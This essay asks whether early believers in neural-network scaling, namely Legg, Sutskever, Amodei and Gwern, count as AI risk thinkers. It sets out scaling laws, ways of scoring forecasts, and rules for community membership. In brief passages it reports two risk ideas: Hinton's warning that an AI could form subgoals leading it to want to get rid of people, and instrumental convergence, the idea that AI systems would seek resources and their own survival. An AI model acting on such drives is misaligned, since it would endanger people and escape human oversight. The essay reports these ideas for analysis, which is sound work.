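# Whether AI scaling pioneers at DeepMind and OpenAI count as AI risk thinkers

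## The claim about foresight and the four people it depends on

Some writers argue that people who feared catastrophe from artificial intelligence foresaw the success of large neural networks better than most machine learning researchers did, and that this is a reason to take their fear seriously. The evidence for this claim is thin because hardly anyone foresaw that success. Much of it comes from four men: Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind; Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI; Dario Amodei, who led research at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic; and Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist. One can argue for or against counting each of them among the worried, and that choice affects how much credit the worried get for foresight.

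### Neural networks and scaling

A neural network is made of many simple mathematical functions called neurons, each of which computes its output from a weighted average of its inputs. The weights, or parameters, start out random. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* uses the example of a network that reads handwritten digits. Its makers show it an image of a 2, strengthen the connections that pushed towards the answer "2" and weaken those that pushed towards anything else. After enough images, the network gives "2" a high probability when the image is a 2, and usually not otherwise. In a network with many layers, it is hard to tell whether to raise or lower a weight in the middle layers. Backpropagation, a method that Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues popularised in 1986, solves this by starting at the last layer and working backwards with the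 chain rule of calculus.

Researchers can try to improve a neural network by finding a cleverer design or by scaling, which means enlarging the network, its training data and its training computation (the total arithmetic computers do to adjust the network's weights). In the 2000s few researchers expected much from scaling. Neural networks had stalled in the 1990s on anything harder than reading cheques, and by 2008 many researchers had moved to other methods. When the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li set out in 2007 to collect ImageNet, a set of 14 million labelled photographs, a mentor told her she had taken the idea "way too far".

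The turning point came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky and Sutskever, then graduate students of Hinton's in Toronto, used two video-game graphics cards to train a network, later known as AlexNet, on a subset of Li's photographs. The correct label was among its top five guesses 85 per cent of the time, ten percentage points better than the previous year's winner of the ImageNet competition. AlexNet's design differed little from networks that Yann LeCun had built in the 1990s, but it had 60 million parameters, compared with 60,000 in a network LeCun described in 1998.

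Spending on computation then rose sharply. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) reproduces estimates that the computation behind leading systems doubled about every two years between 1960 and 2010, then every 5.7 months until around 2015, and about every 9.9 months after that. Some of this computation went into language models, networks that learn to predict the next word of a text. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) had 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-3 (announced May 2020) had 175 billion and much the same design. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the essay that made his name on this subject, Gwern stressed that GPT-3 could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had trained it to do so.

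Part of this was predictable. OpenAI's researchers had found that a language model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as computation grows. In the version that Gwern uses, the error L depends on the computation C as

L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048),

where C counts petaflop/s-days, each of them a day's work at a million billion operations per second. GPT-3 took about 3,640 of these, which gives an error of 1.73. A thousand times more computation would bring it down to 1.24. Put another way, every tenfold increase in computation takes off about a tenth of the remaining error, which sounds like a poor bargain until one sees what the larger models can do with the difference. The formula covers only the error, though. Gwern knew of no one who had predicted in numbers that the new abilities would appear at the size where they did.

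By late 2026 the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. They also write most of the code at the leading companies that build them and do a growing share of the research there.

### The people who worried

The AI risk community began to form in about 2000, the year Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The institute first aimed to build a safe advanced AI. According to Burden et al., it only later shifted its focus from hastening such a system to the dangers of one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. In 2009, Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning where AI was a constant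 topic. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought concern about AI risk to a wide public.

Many of the later recruits and much of the money came from effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out, by evidence and argument, how to do the most good. In its early years, the public knew it mainly for donations to malaria charities. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Dylan Matthews (2026) recalls going to one of its conferences as a journalist in 2015 and finding that most of his conversations there were about AI risk. Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, sat on the main panel.

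*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, an academic study of the network, treats it as a single community because its members share values and ways of producing knowledge, citing their forums, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. They did much of this work outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes an intellectual ecosystem that shed academia's baggage and perhaps some of its strengths.

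The risk community was small. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the field had about 400 full-time workers in 2022, some 300 of them in technical research, after a decade of slow growth up to 2020. By comparison, the three largest machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, accepted about 2,700 papers in 2019, most with several authors. The count of 400 is rough because it covers people at organisations with a safety programme and misses researchers elsewhere who work on the same problems. It includes DeepMind and OpenAI because both employ safety teams. So some companies employed people from both the risk community and mainstream machine learning, the academic and industrial field with its own journals, conferences and employers, well before anyone tried to compare the two groups' records.

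### Ngo's statement of the claim

For years, critics' standard reply to people worried about AI risk was that experts did not share their concern. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* describes how this reply changed. At first, critics said that only internet crackpots believed in the risk. After Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and many academics said they were concerned, critics replied that no real AI experts were, and *Popular Science* ran an article headlined "Bill Gates Fears AI, But AI Researchers Know Better".

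The claim about foresight reverses that reply. If the experts misjudged how fast their own field would move, their calm about where it was heading carries less weight. Richard Ngo, whom the effective altruist careers organisation 80,000 Hours interviewed as an OpenAI researcher, makes the claim in *Visualizing the deep learning revolution* (2023). He writes that very few people predicted how fast AI would progress, and that many of those who did also predicted existential risk from it, meaning a danger of human extinction or of something as bad and as permanent. He attributes the progress mainly to scaling up simple algorithms and less to deeper theoretical understanding, so a claim about the speed of AI easily becomes a claim about who foresaw scaling.

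The claim is about the few people who were right, and it leaves open how people worried about AI risk did on average. A community could supply most of a field's good forecasts even if most of its members forecast badly or not at all. Because so few people were right, the result depends heavily on how each one is classified. Three of the four men here are on Gwern's 2020 list of five exceptions, so reclassifying any one of those three changes the result by a fifth.

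Matthews makes a looser version of the claim. He wrote a sceptical article after that 2015 conference, but now says he was plainly wrong and trusts "this specific community of people much, much more". He mostly means Chris Olah, Amanda Askell and Buck Shlegeris, who went on to careers in AI safety. He credits them with being open to the idea that AI might soon matter enormously and with committing their careers to it. That deserves credit, but it is an easier test than Ngo's, because a person can commit a career to AI without having a view about whether large neural networks will be what makes it matter.

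### Four people on the border

Gwern writes that in 2010 everyone in the world who truly believed in deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, would have fitted into a moderate-sized conference room, and that three of them were founding DeepMind. Legg, one of the three, had estimated in a December 2009 blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009), that 2025 was the most likely year for roughly human-level AI, with a 90 per cent chance that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036.

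Upcoming's *Machine super intelligence* (2009), a notice for one of Shane Legg's talks, mentions that he won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute after his doctorate. *Do people seriously worry about existential risk from AI?* quotes him calling superintelligent AI "the number one risk for this century". But he made his career building AI, and in a 2009 passage reproduced in *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI*, he called the Singularity Institute's strategy a bet on one horse that was almost certain to fail. He was not comfortably part of the mainstream then either. Most researchers he knew who were working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human mental abilities, kept the term out of their papers because they feared colleagues would think them cranks. His foresight is also debatable, since he wrote in the same post that the main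 question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. Gwern later named this view the weak scaling hypothesis, as distinct from the strong one, which holds that a simple network only needs to be made larger.

Sutskever has the clearest claim to have been right. He helped build AlexNet as a talented graduate student, spent a few years at Google and co-founded OpenAI in 2015. In a remark that Gwern quotes, he said that the ideas for deep learning were all there, and that the field lacked data, computing power and the "conviction" that the combination would work. But he acquired that conviction in Hinton's laboratory, among other machine learning researchers. His best-known work on risk came a decade after AlexNet. In 2023 he became joint head of an OpenAI team meant to keep systems smarter than people under control, and in 2024 he founded a company called Safe Superintelligence. He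 can be called a risk thinker on the basis of his whole career, but not on the basis of his work in 2012 alone.

The order is different for Amodei. In October 2013, while he was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, he met Yudkowsky and others to discuss MIRI's strategy, and MIRI (2014) described him in its summary as a member of the effective altruism community. He went on to Google Brain and then OpenAI, and he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, he and his sister Daniela later listed that paper among the safety work that brought Anthropic's founders together.

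The case for counting Amodei is weaker because he agreed so little with the people at the community's centre. At the 2013 meeting he discussed one of Yudkowsky's standard examples of AI going wrong, a machine told to maximise smiles that fills the universe with smiling faces, and thought it an implausible type of failure. He also expected that people could inspect the inner state of a question-answering AI without much trouble. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) contains the transcript, in which Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell opens the discussion by saying that he, Amodei and a third participant often told each other that MIRI's strategy was bad. Eight years later, in an exchange with Ngo, Yudkowsky allowed that GPT-3 was some evidence for "the Dario viewpoint". If the risk community gets credit for Amodei's foresight, the credit comes from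 a member whose view of AI its founder regarded as a rival to his own.

Gwern is the only one of the four who never helped build these systems. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel introduces him in *Anonymous Writer Who Predicted AI Trajectory On $12K/year Salary* as one of the first people to see the scaling of language models coming. *About Gwern* lists MIRI, with the dates 2012 to 2013, among the organizations he worked for, published in or consulted for. The same list includes *Wired* and the FBI, so MIRI's inclusion is weak evidence of allegiance to the risk community.

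It is harder to establish when Gwern was right. He published his essay after GPT-3 had appeared, and he says in it that when he first took an interest in AI in 2004, he was "highly skeptical" of the people who believed in scaling. GPT-3 still surprised him in 2020. He had expected a model closer to 100 billion parameters and had thought the returns to size were already starting to diminish.

For each of the four, we need to find out whether he was right about scaling before most of the field accepted it, and whether he was an AI risk thinker at the time. If a man bet on large networks in 2012 and began to worry about them in 2023, his bet cannot show that worried people have better foresight. A forecast made after the result is known also deserves little credit, however early its author joined the community.

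## What counts as having foreseen scaling

Five different achievements get called foresight about scaling. A person may have extrapolated the growth of computer hardware to a date for human-level AI, held the weak scaling hypothesis, held the strong one, staked money or a career on larger models, or explained their success after it had happened. A person can easily have done one without the others. For example, someone can name the right decade while expecting the wrong method, or back large networks for years without naming a date. Legg, Sutskever, Amodei and Gwern have claims to different achievements, so each achievement needs its own test.

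### Dates from hardware growth

One way to predict when AI will arrive is to estimate a brain's computing power and use the falling price of computation to project when a machine that powerful will become affordable. Gwern gives the most credit for this kind of forecast to the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1998 Moravec expected machines costing about $1,000 to reach the range between lizard and mouse in the 2010s and to rival a human in the 2020s. He also explained why AI would seem to stand still until then. Supercomputers would be powerful enough much earlier, but their owners would reserve them for work such as physics simulations. AlexNet later ran on a computer that cost perhaps $1,500 to build.

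We can use a price list to check whether the hardware arrived on time. Checking whether human-level AI arrived with it requires a definition of "human-level", which the forecaster should have written down beforehand. Earlier forecasts deserve more credit, so a 1998 forecast of a date in the 2020s would count for more than Legg's, which he published in 2009. Even a correct date doesn't identify the method, because it fits any program that needs as much computation as a brain, whether or not that program is a neural network.

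Similar reasoning has also failed badly, and anyone who counts Moravec's lizard comparison as a successful forecast has to count I. J. Good's as a failed one. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced old AI forecasts to their original sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, quotes Good, a mathematician, comparing machines to much the same series of animals in 1962. Good thought that if people could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with a baby's at many times the expense, and he guessed the year would be 1978. In 1965 he thought it more likely than not that a machine far cleverer than any human would exist before the century ended, and by 1970 his estimate was 1994, give or take ten years.

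### The weak and the strong hypothesis

Gwern's essay distinguishes two views among people who think computation is important to AI. On the weak hypothesis, computation is necessary and helps researchers search for the right algorithms, but they must still find them piece by piece. On the strong hypothesis, once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train larger networks on more varied data. Sophisticated behaviour then emerges because it is the easiest way to do well on all of that data at once.

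The case for the strong version starts with what a model must learn to predict text. In Gwern's example, a program that guesses at random needs 8 bits of information per character. Learning how often each letter occurs brings this down to about 5 bits, learning to spell brings it to 3 or 4, and at around 2 bits the sentences begin to make sense. The remaining errors are rare and hard to remove. A model that always picks the right pronoun for a woman called Janelle beats one that guesses between "he" and "she" by less than 0.02 bits per character, though any human reader would notice the mistake. People get down to about 0.7 bits. Gwern reasons that a model would have to handle causality, common sense and people's motives to match them, because the last errors depend on these. He admits that this argument never convinced him by itself. It shows that a good enough predictor would have to be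 intelligent, but not that any network people can afford to train would become that good.

Gwern placed DeepMind in the weak camp. On his account, the company expected to replicate a mammal's brain module by module, and thought that human-level AI would be a short step from rat-level AI. He used this to explain why DeepMind, with far more money and staff than OpenAI, had not built GPT-3. This is an outsider's inference from the company's research, and he says in a footnote that he means Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, in particular, and is unsure about Legg. Using a lot of computation does not show which hypothesis a company holds. Gwern cites an estimate that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero took about 1,860 petaflop/s-days, half as much as GPT-3, some three years earlier.

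The weak hypothesis would be right if researchers reached general intelligence by assembling separately invented parts, and wrong if they reached it by enlarging a plain network. The strong hypothesis would fail if models stopped improving while data and computation were still plentiful, or if they kept getting better at prediction but their other abilities did not improve. In a 2023 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, Amodei described two more ways it could fail. The architecture might be wrong, or training on next-word prediction might concentrate on common words and neglect the rare ones that matter most for a skill such as programming.

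In early 2020 some researchers openly opposed the strong hypothesis. One group noted that doubling a model's size improved results by only 1.5 per cent on LAMBADA, a test in which a model supplies the last word of a passage. They concluded that adding further orders of magnitude of hardware and data was "not the path forward". *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) then introduced GPT-3 and reported that it scored 76 per cent on LAMBADA, eight points above the previous best, and 86 per cent when the prompt included worked examples.

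A statement of the strong hypothesis therefore counts most as foresight if it was made before May 2020. Such statements were still unusual for some months afterwards. Gwern noted in late October that nobody else had trained a comparable network of more than 17 billion parameters. By December 2021, when *Scaling Language Models* (2021) described DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher, the idea had lost most of its novelty. The cutoff for the weak hypothesis is earlier, around the time of AlexNet in 2012, because after that anyone could see that the leading systems were using more and more computation.

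### What a scaling law predicts

The most exact forecasts in this subject concern average error. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI trained networks of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that error fell as a power of model size, of data and of computation. Gwern's formula, L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048), is a version of the law for computation. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. L is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model with error L predicts as well as one that always narrows the choice to e^L equally likely tokens. GPT-3's error was 1.73 at 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computation, which is equivalent to choosing among between five and six tokens. For a thousand times more computation,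 the formula predicts an error of 1.24, equivalent to about three and a half tokens.

Gwern put GPT-2's error at 3.3 and concluded that GPT-3 had roughly halved it. But his 3.3 is in bits, which use logarithms to base 2, while the formula uses natural logarithms. On the formula's scale, GPT-2's error was about 2.3, so the reduction was closer to a quarter. This makes GPT-3 more surprising, because its new abilities came with a smaller improvement in prediction than Gwern thought. It also means that the next thousandfold increase, which cuts the error by 28 per cent, would bring about the same proportional improvement.

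Someone who trusted the scaling curve in early 2020 had good grounds to predict how large GPT-3's error would be, but few to predict any particular skill. Kaplan and colleagues warned that January that smooth improvement in the error "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability". GPT-3's results were uneven in ways that nobody could have predicted from the curve. On one set of trivia questions it scored 71 per cent, ahead of systems trained for the task. On another set, Natural Questions, it scored 30 per cent, against 37 for a specially trained system that also had to answer from memory. Putting examples in the prompt lowered the smallest model's score on LAMBADA by almost 20 per cent and raised GPT-3's by 10. Amodei told Patel that the problem was like the weather, where one can predict the averages well but a particular day hardly at all.

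Kaplan and colleagues also estimated where their law should fail. Error cannot fall to zero because text is partly unpredictable, and under their recipe the training data grew too slowly to support the predicted improvement indefinitely. They put the point of failure at an error of 1.7 and roughly 10,000 petaflop/s-days of computation, give or take a factor of ten. GPT-3 used about a third of that computation, and Gwern's thousandfold extrapolation extends to about 360 times the point of failure. He made the figure of 1.24 conditional on the curve continuing that far, which Kaplan and colleagues did not expect.

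Later work changed the recipe more than the general trend. Brown and colleagues followed the curve for two more orders of magnitude and saw only small deviations. Gopher missed its own trend line noticeably, and *Scaling Language Models* left open whether the model had trained too little or the trend itself was bending. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded that the large models of the day had all trained on too little data. With ten times more computation, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model about 5.5 times larger and the data only 1.8 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained over 400 models, found that the two should grow in equal proportion. As a test they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same computation as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data, and it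 beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. Their formula is

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is a floor that no amount of scaling removes. It applies to their own collection of text, so it is not directly comparable with GPT-3's 1.73. By this formula, Chinchilla's advantage over Gopher comes to only about 0.05.

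Much of the disagreement between the two recipes came from how parameters were counted. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, point out that Kaplan and colleagues left out the parameters that encode the vocabulary. These make up a large share of a small network, and most of the networks in the 2020 study were small. The newer formula has also needed correction. A replication attempt, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), led to new constants, which raised the floor from 1.69 to 1.82. At Meta, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that the formula is inaccurate when a model is very large or very small for its data, and cut the prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 3 by letting size and data interact. A scaling law is best read as a local empirical model that may have a different slope elsewhere, as *From Approximation to Emergence*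 (2026) presents it.

The January 2020 paper was right that larger models would keep improving. Its suggestion that "big models may be more important than big data" was wrong, and for two years companies built models that were too large for their data. Believers in either hypothesis can cite the correction, which was to train smaller models on more data, as support. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats this change as equivalent to having more computation, which suits the weak hypothesis because researchers had to discover something before they could get the full benefit of scaling. A defender of the strong hypothesis can answer that the network stayed the same and that the discovery was about how to enlarge it.

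### Explanations and fair scoring

Explaining GPT-3 once it existed was much easier than predicting it. Gwern's essay explains it after the fact, and the result had surprised him. Such an explanation can be correct and useful, but only its forecasts about what would happen after publication can count as foresight. Gwern made some forecasts, including that models with ten trillion parameters or fewer would solve many tests of common sense, such as WinoGrande. That forecast could turn out wrong because it specifies a test and a model size.

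Gwern challenged the sceptics to say whether they had predicted, in writing, abilities like GPT-3's. Believers should have to meet the same demand, because memory and reputation are poor substitutes for a text. In 1970, for example, *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human within three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser found enough errors in the article to doubt the quotation. Even a genuine quotation can mislead out of context. Herbert Simon, another pioneer, wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable of any human work within twenty years, but in the same passage he explained which jobs people would keep.

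The text also needs a date that others can confirm, which matters for private writings such as Amodei's document on the "big blob of compute", and it needs a probability. In 1977 John McCarthy, the founder of Stanford's AI project, thought the necessary work would take "five to 500 years", a range that almost no outcome could contradict. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 27 per cent expected human-level AI within twenty years and 42 per cent expected it to take more than fifty, but apparently nobody asked them how sure they were. Someone who was 55 per cent confident therefore looks the same as someone who was 95 per cent confident. Legg's 2009 forecast is unusual in giving a range with a probability.

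A forecast also counts only if people can tell whether it came true. In 1957 Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. The chess prediction was plainly wrong by 1967, but whether the music prediction came true depends on which critics one asks.

The hardest requirement is to count failed predictions, since admirers collect the successful ones. Amodei told Patel that he had been right about some things and wrong about most, and that being right about a tenth of them was enough to put a person well ahead of many others. If so, readers can learn little about his foresight from his successes alone. The surviving record also overrepresents some groups. Muehlhauser examined one collection of AI forecasts and found that about 70 per cent came from three sources: the earliest AI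 scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. A group that likes to publish forecasts will leave more correct ones on record than an equally skilled group that does not.

### A builder's bet and a bystander's forecast

People can also show belief in scaling by what they do. OpenAI began as a nonprofit that lived on donations. Gwern says it set up a company that could take investment because it needed to pay for ever larger models, and he put the cost of training GPT-3 at about $5 million. Such commitments are harder to fake than opinions. They count as foresight if they came before the result, so before 2012 for image recognition and before 2020 for language. A bet on scaling succeeds if the larger model does what smaller ones could not.

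A person can sensibly bet on scaling without being confident that it will work. If the stake is c and the payoff is b when scaling works, the bet is worth taking at any probability above c/b. A founder whose payoff is twenty times the stake should therefore bet even at a 6 per cent chance of success. Gwern thinks OpenAI also had little to lose, because it could never have beaten DeepMind by using DeepMind's own methods. OpenAI's founders may have been nearly certain about scaling, but their decision to bet on it does not prove that they were.

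A builder also helps to make the forecast come true. According to Gwern, the methods behind GPT-3 would have worked earlier, but nobody was willing to risk a few million dollars on them. Belief can't make a network's error fall along a smooth curve, so a builder's success is still evidence about neural networks. But the builder decides when to run the experiment, so a builder's forecast of the date is partly a statement of intent. Moravec had a harder task because he had to predict both what the machines would be able to do and when somebody would fund the experiments.

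Builders can fail even when the belief they act on is right. The computer scientist Peter Norvig recalls that Hinton came to Berkeley in about 1981 and talked about neural networks, which excited Norvig and his fellow students enough to build one. On its first real problem the network ran overnight and then for another day without converging, so they gave up and went back to systems based on hand-coded knowledge. Gwern estimates that a 2020 graphics processor could have done the whole computation in 0.8 milliseconds. An observer could have kept believing in neural networks for the next thirty years without risking anything, but a researcher who committed a career to them in 1981 needed patience and a patient employer. Those who ran out of either seldom appear in accounts of who foresaw what, which makes the remaining builders look like better judges than they may have been.

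Builders also see the evidence first. Amodei co-wrote the January 2020 paper on scaling laws, and Sutskever discussed the work and gave feedback on drafts, according to its acknowledgements. Both men could study the curves before outsiders could read about them. By the time OpenAI trained GPT-3, they had better grounds for confidence in it than any outsider, which also made their confidence less impressive as a forecast.

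## What makes someone an AI risk thinker

People may call someone an AI risk thinker because he expects an AI catastrophe, works to prevent one, or belongs to the organisations and forums that formed around that concern. Usually the same person meets all three criteria. Legg, Sutskever, Amodei and Gwern often meet some but not others, so whether they count depends on the rule used. Five rules are worth defining exactly: belief, work, ties, self-description and recognition by others.

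### Where scholars draw the boundary

Researchers disagree about what counts as AI safety research. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that many people, if asked, would define it as any work meant to reduce harm from AI, including biased algorithms and breaches of privacy, but that in practice they often reserve the term for work on catastrophes that future systems might cause. Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer the broad definition, partly because a field's boundaries affect whom politicians and the public treat as experts. That is a good reason to use it when deciding who should advise governments. But the claim about foresight concerns people who feared catastrophe, so it can't be tested with a definition that includes every researcher on algorithmic bias.

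*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors, describes a group of people rather than a topic. The group formed when overlapping communities interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a moral priority) merged. The paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who reads *Superintelligence* in a university club, takes a job building large language models and spends free time on forum papers about making such models safer. The student is joining this community while working as an ordinary machine learning engineer.

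Ahmed and her co-authors distinguish this community from researchers in AI ethics, who concentrate on harms that AI already causes. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences and found that 83 per cent of collaborations were within one of the two groups. Dividing the field into risk thinkers and everyone else therefore counts many people who worry about other problems with AI as unworried.

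*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) also cites Ahmed's study for the points that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation and that its members may end up thinking alike. This matters when counting correct forecasts, because if five people read the same forum and defer to the same authors, their five forecasts may amount to one and deserve less credit than five from strangers.

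### Belief

A person meets the belief rule if they have estimated at least a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI will kill humanity or permanently take control from it. Most people never give a number, so calling this one of the greatest dangers humanity faces also counts. The evidence can be an interview, a signed statement or a private letter with a reliable date.

The 10 per cent threshold is a convention, and people who give such numbers don't intend them to be that precise. Hinton, for example, puts the chance of extinction in the coming decades at 10 to 20 per cent, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026). When Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that the figure had no basis in science or research, Hinton answered that he was not predicting anything and only wanted people to understand that something extremely serious could really happen. He said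 nobody would get into a car with a 10 per cent chance of rolling over. A month earlier, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026), he had told the BBC that 10 per cent did not seem unreasonable and 1 per cent would be silly, but that nobody knew how to make the estimate. Hinton clearly thinks the danger is serious, and whether he counts as an AI risk thinker should not depend on whether the threshold is 10 per cent or 15.

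The rule excludes some people who have spent their careers on the problem. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 1 per cent doesn't qualify, even though a 1 per cent chance of eight billion people dying means 80 million expected deaths, which is reason enough to work on it. The rule also includes people who once gave a high number in a survey and never thought about it again. Since May 2023 it has included many of the most senior people in the field. That month, more than 100 professors of AI and leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

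A person may fail the rule because they rejected the argument or because they never encountered it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that 63 per cent of the AI experts it surveyed were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all seek resources and their own survival because these help with almost any goal. Experts who knew such concepts tended to be more concerned. The paper suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity, but worry may also lead people to read about the subject. An expert who considered the danger and dismissed it is a better comparison for the foresight claim than one who had no opinion.

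### Work

The work rule asks for research or writing, under a real name or a pen name, whose stated aim is to reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe. But researchers often left that aim unstated. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Amodei co-wrote in 2016, described its subject as "unintended and harmful behavior" arising from poor design, which covers small accidents as well as catastrophes. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) opened by remarking that no technical research agenda known to its authors explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. A researcher could therefore have spent the 2010s trying to prevent human extinction without publishing anything that mentioned it. For those years, papers need support from letters, talks or interviews to show what a researcher was aiming for.

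Anyone who sorts papers by vocabulary makes the opposite mistake and counts too many people. Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 conference papers for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then had a language model check the matches. This left 9,634 authors who had written only on safety between 2020 and 2025, while the field had about 400 full-time workers in 2022. Most authors in the collection appear just once, but requiring two papers would still leave 1,233 people. Many of them presumably study how to make models reliable without thinking about catastrophe.

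What counts as safety work also changes. *A genealogy of AI safety* finds that work on foundations and strategy made up 67 per cent of the field's notable events between 2005 and 2013, and 6 per cent between 2024 and 2026. In Legg's early career, a philosopher could pass the work rule far more easily than an engineer, however worried the engineer was. More recently, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it, has become part of mainstream machine learning. Someone using it today may just be finishing a product, even though those who worked on it in 2017 may well have done so for safety reasons.

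### Ties

A person meets the criterion of ties to the community if they have taken money from one of its organisations, worked for one, or regularly taken part in the community's forums and meetings. These ties are easier to check than motives because payrolls, grant lists and posting histories usually show whether they exist.

Taking a grant or belonging to a community is weak evidence of what a person thinks. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), a conversation with Hendrix, Ahmed described computer science professors who took grants from the FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency trader Sam Bankman-Fried, to get a semester off from teaching. They treated the money like any other grant and did not look into the ideas behind it. She had also met people wearing effective altruism merchandise who told her that they liked the community but did not agree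 with all its ideas. Similarly, when Elon Musk pledged $10 million for academic research on AI safety in 2015, researchers who might have been expected to mock him applied for the money instead, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015).

The rule excludes anyone who came to worry about AI risk independently, and it can miss community members who hide their connections. Ahmed and her colleagues have seen forum posts advising people to omit or play down a project's link to effective altruism. Close ties to the community also don't imply any particular view of neural networks, since Yudkowsky, its founder, was an early doubter.

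### Self-description and recognition

Under the self-description rule, a person counts if they have publicly called themselves part of the AI safety or AI risk community, or have named reducing the risk as a main aim of their work. The rule relies on what people say about themselves, which they say under pressure from employers and colleagues. Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher who announced his resignation from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose careful words for the press and express fear in private. The rule would exclude them, but it would include a company founder who talks about safety mainly to attract staff. The terms people use also change. The British government's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in 2025, so a researcher may drop the word "safety" without changing their mind.

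The recognition rule relies on what others call a person, preferably others who know the field and have no stake in the argument. MIRI's 2014 description of Amodei as a member of the effective altruism community is useful evidence because MIRI wrote it before anyone was tracking who had been right about scaling. Later labels are less trustworthy. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed said that about a fifth of the people on *Time* magazine's recent lists of the 100 most influential people in AI came from AI safety, and that readers could mistake their views for the consensus. People get onto such lists by being famous, so an obscure person who worries about AI risk has little chance of being recognized.

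People who assign the labels also have motives. Émile Torres, an AI safety writer turned critic, told Hendrix that all the leading AI companies came out of one ideological movement. Defining the movement that broadly lets critics blame it for the race to build AGI and lets admirers credit it for scaling. Both sides may therefore call someone a member because of his success.

### Dated membership and the case of Hinton

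Each of the five rules has a dated and an undated version. Dated membership requires evidence from before the forecast or bet, while undated membership allows evidence from any time in the person's life.

Hinton's case shows how much it can matter whether membership is dated. He took his doctorate in AI in 1978, kept working on neural networks when they were unpopular, and was the senior author of the AlexNet paper in 2012. In May 2023 he left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, and in September 2026 he addressed a briefing for American senators. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports his warning that an AI could develop subgoals that lead it to want to get rid of people. AI risk thinkers can claim his bet on neural networks, one of the most important in the history of AI, only if membership is undated, because he made it long before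 he gave any public sign of worry.

Hinton's change of mind was less sudden than this suggests. In 2015 a *New Yorker* reporter heard him talking to Bostrom after a conference at the Royal Society in London. Hinton expected AI "no sooner than 2070" and said he was in the camp that saw no hope, because political systems would use it to terrorise people. When the reporter asked whether people could control an AI, he replied that less intelligent things had a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. He already accepted a main premise of the case for AI risk, though he thought the danger was more than fifty years away and expected the harm to come from governments. He gave no probability of catastrophe. In 2015 he might have met the belief rule on a generous reading, though he would not have on a strict one, and this was already three years after AlexNet.

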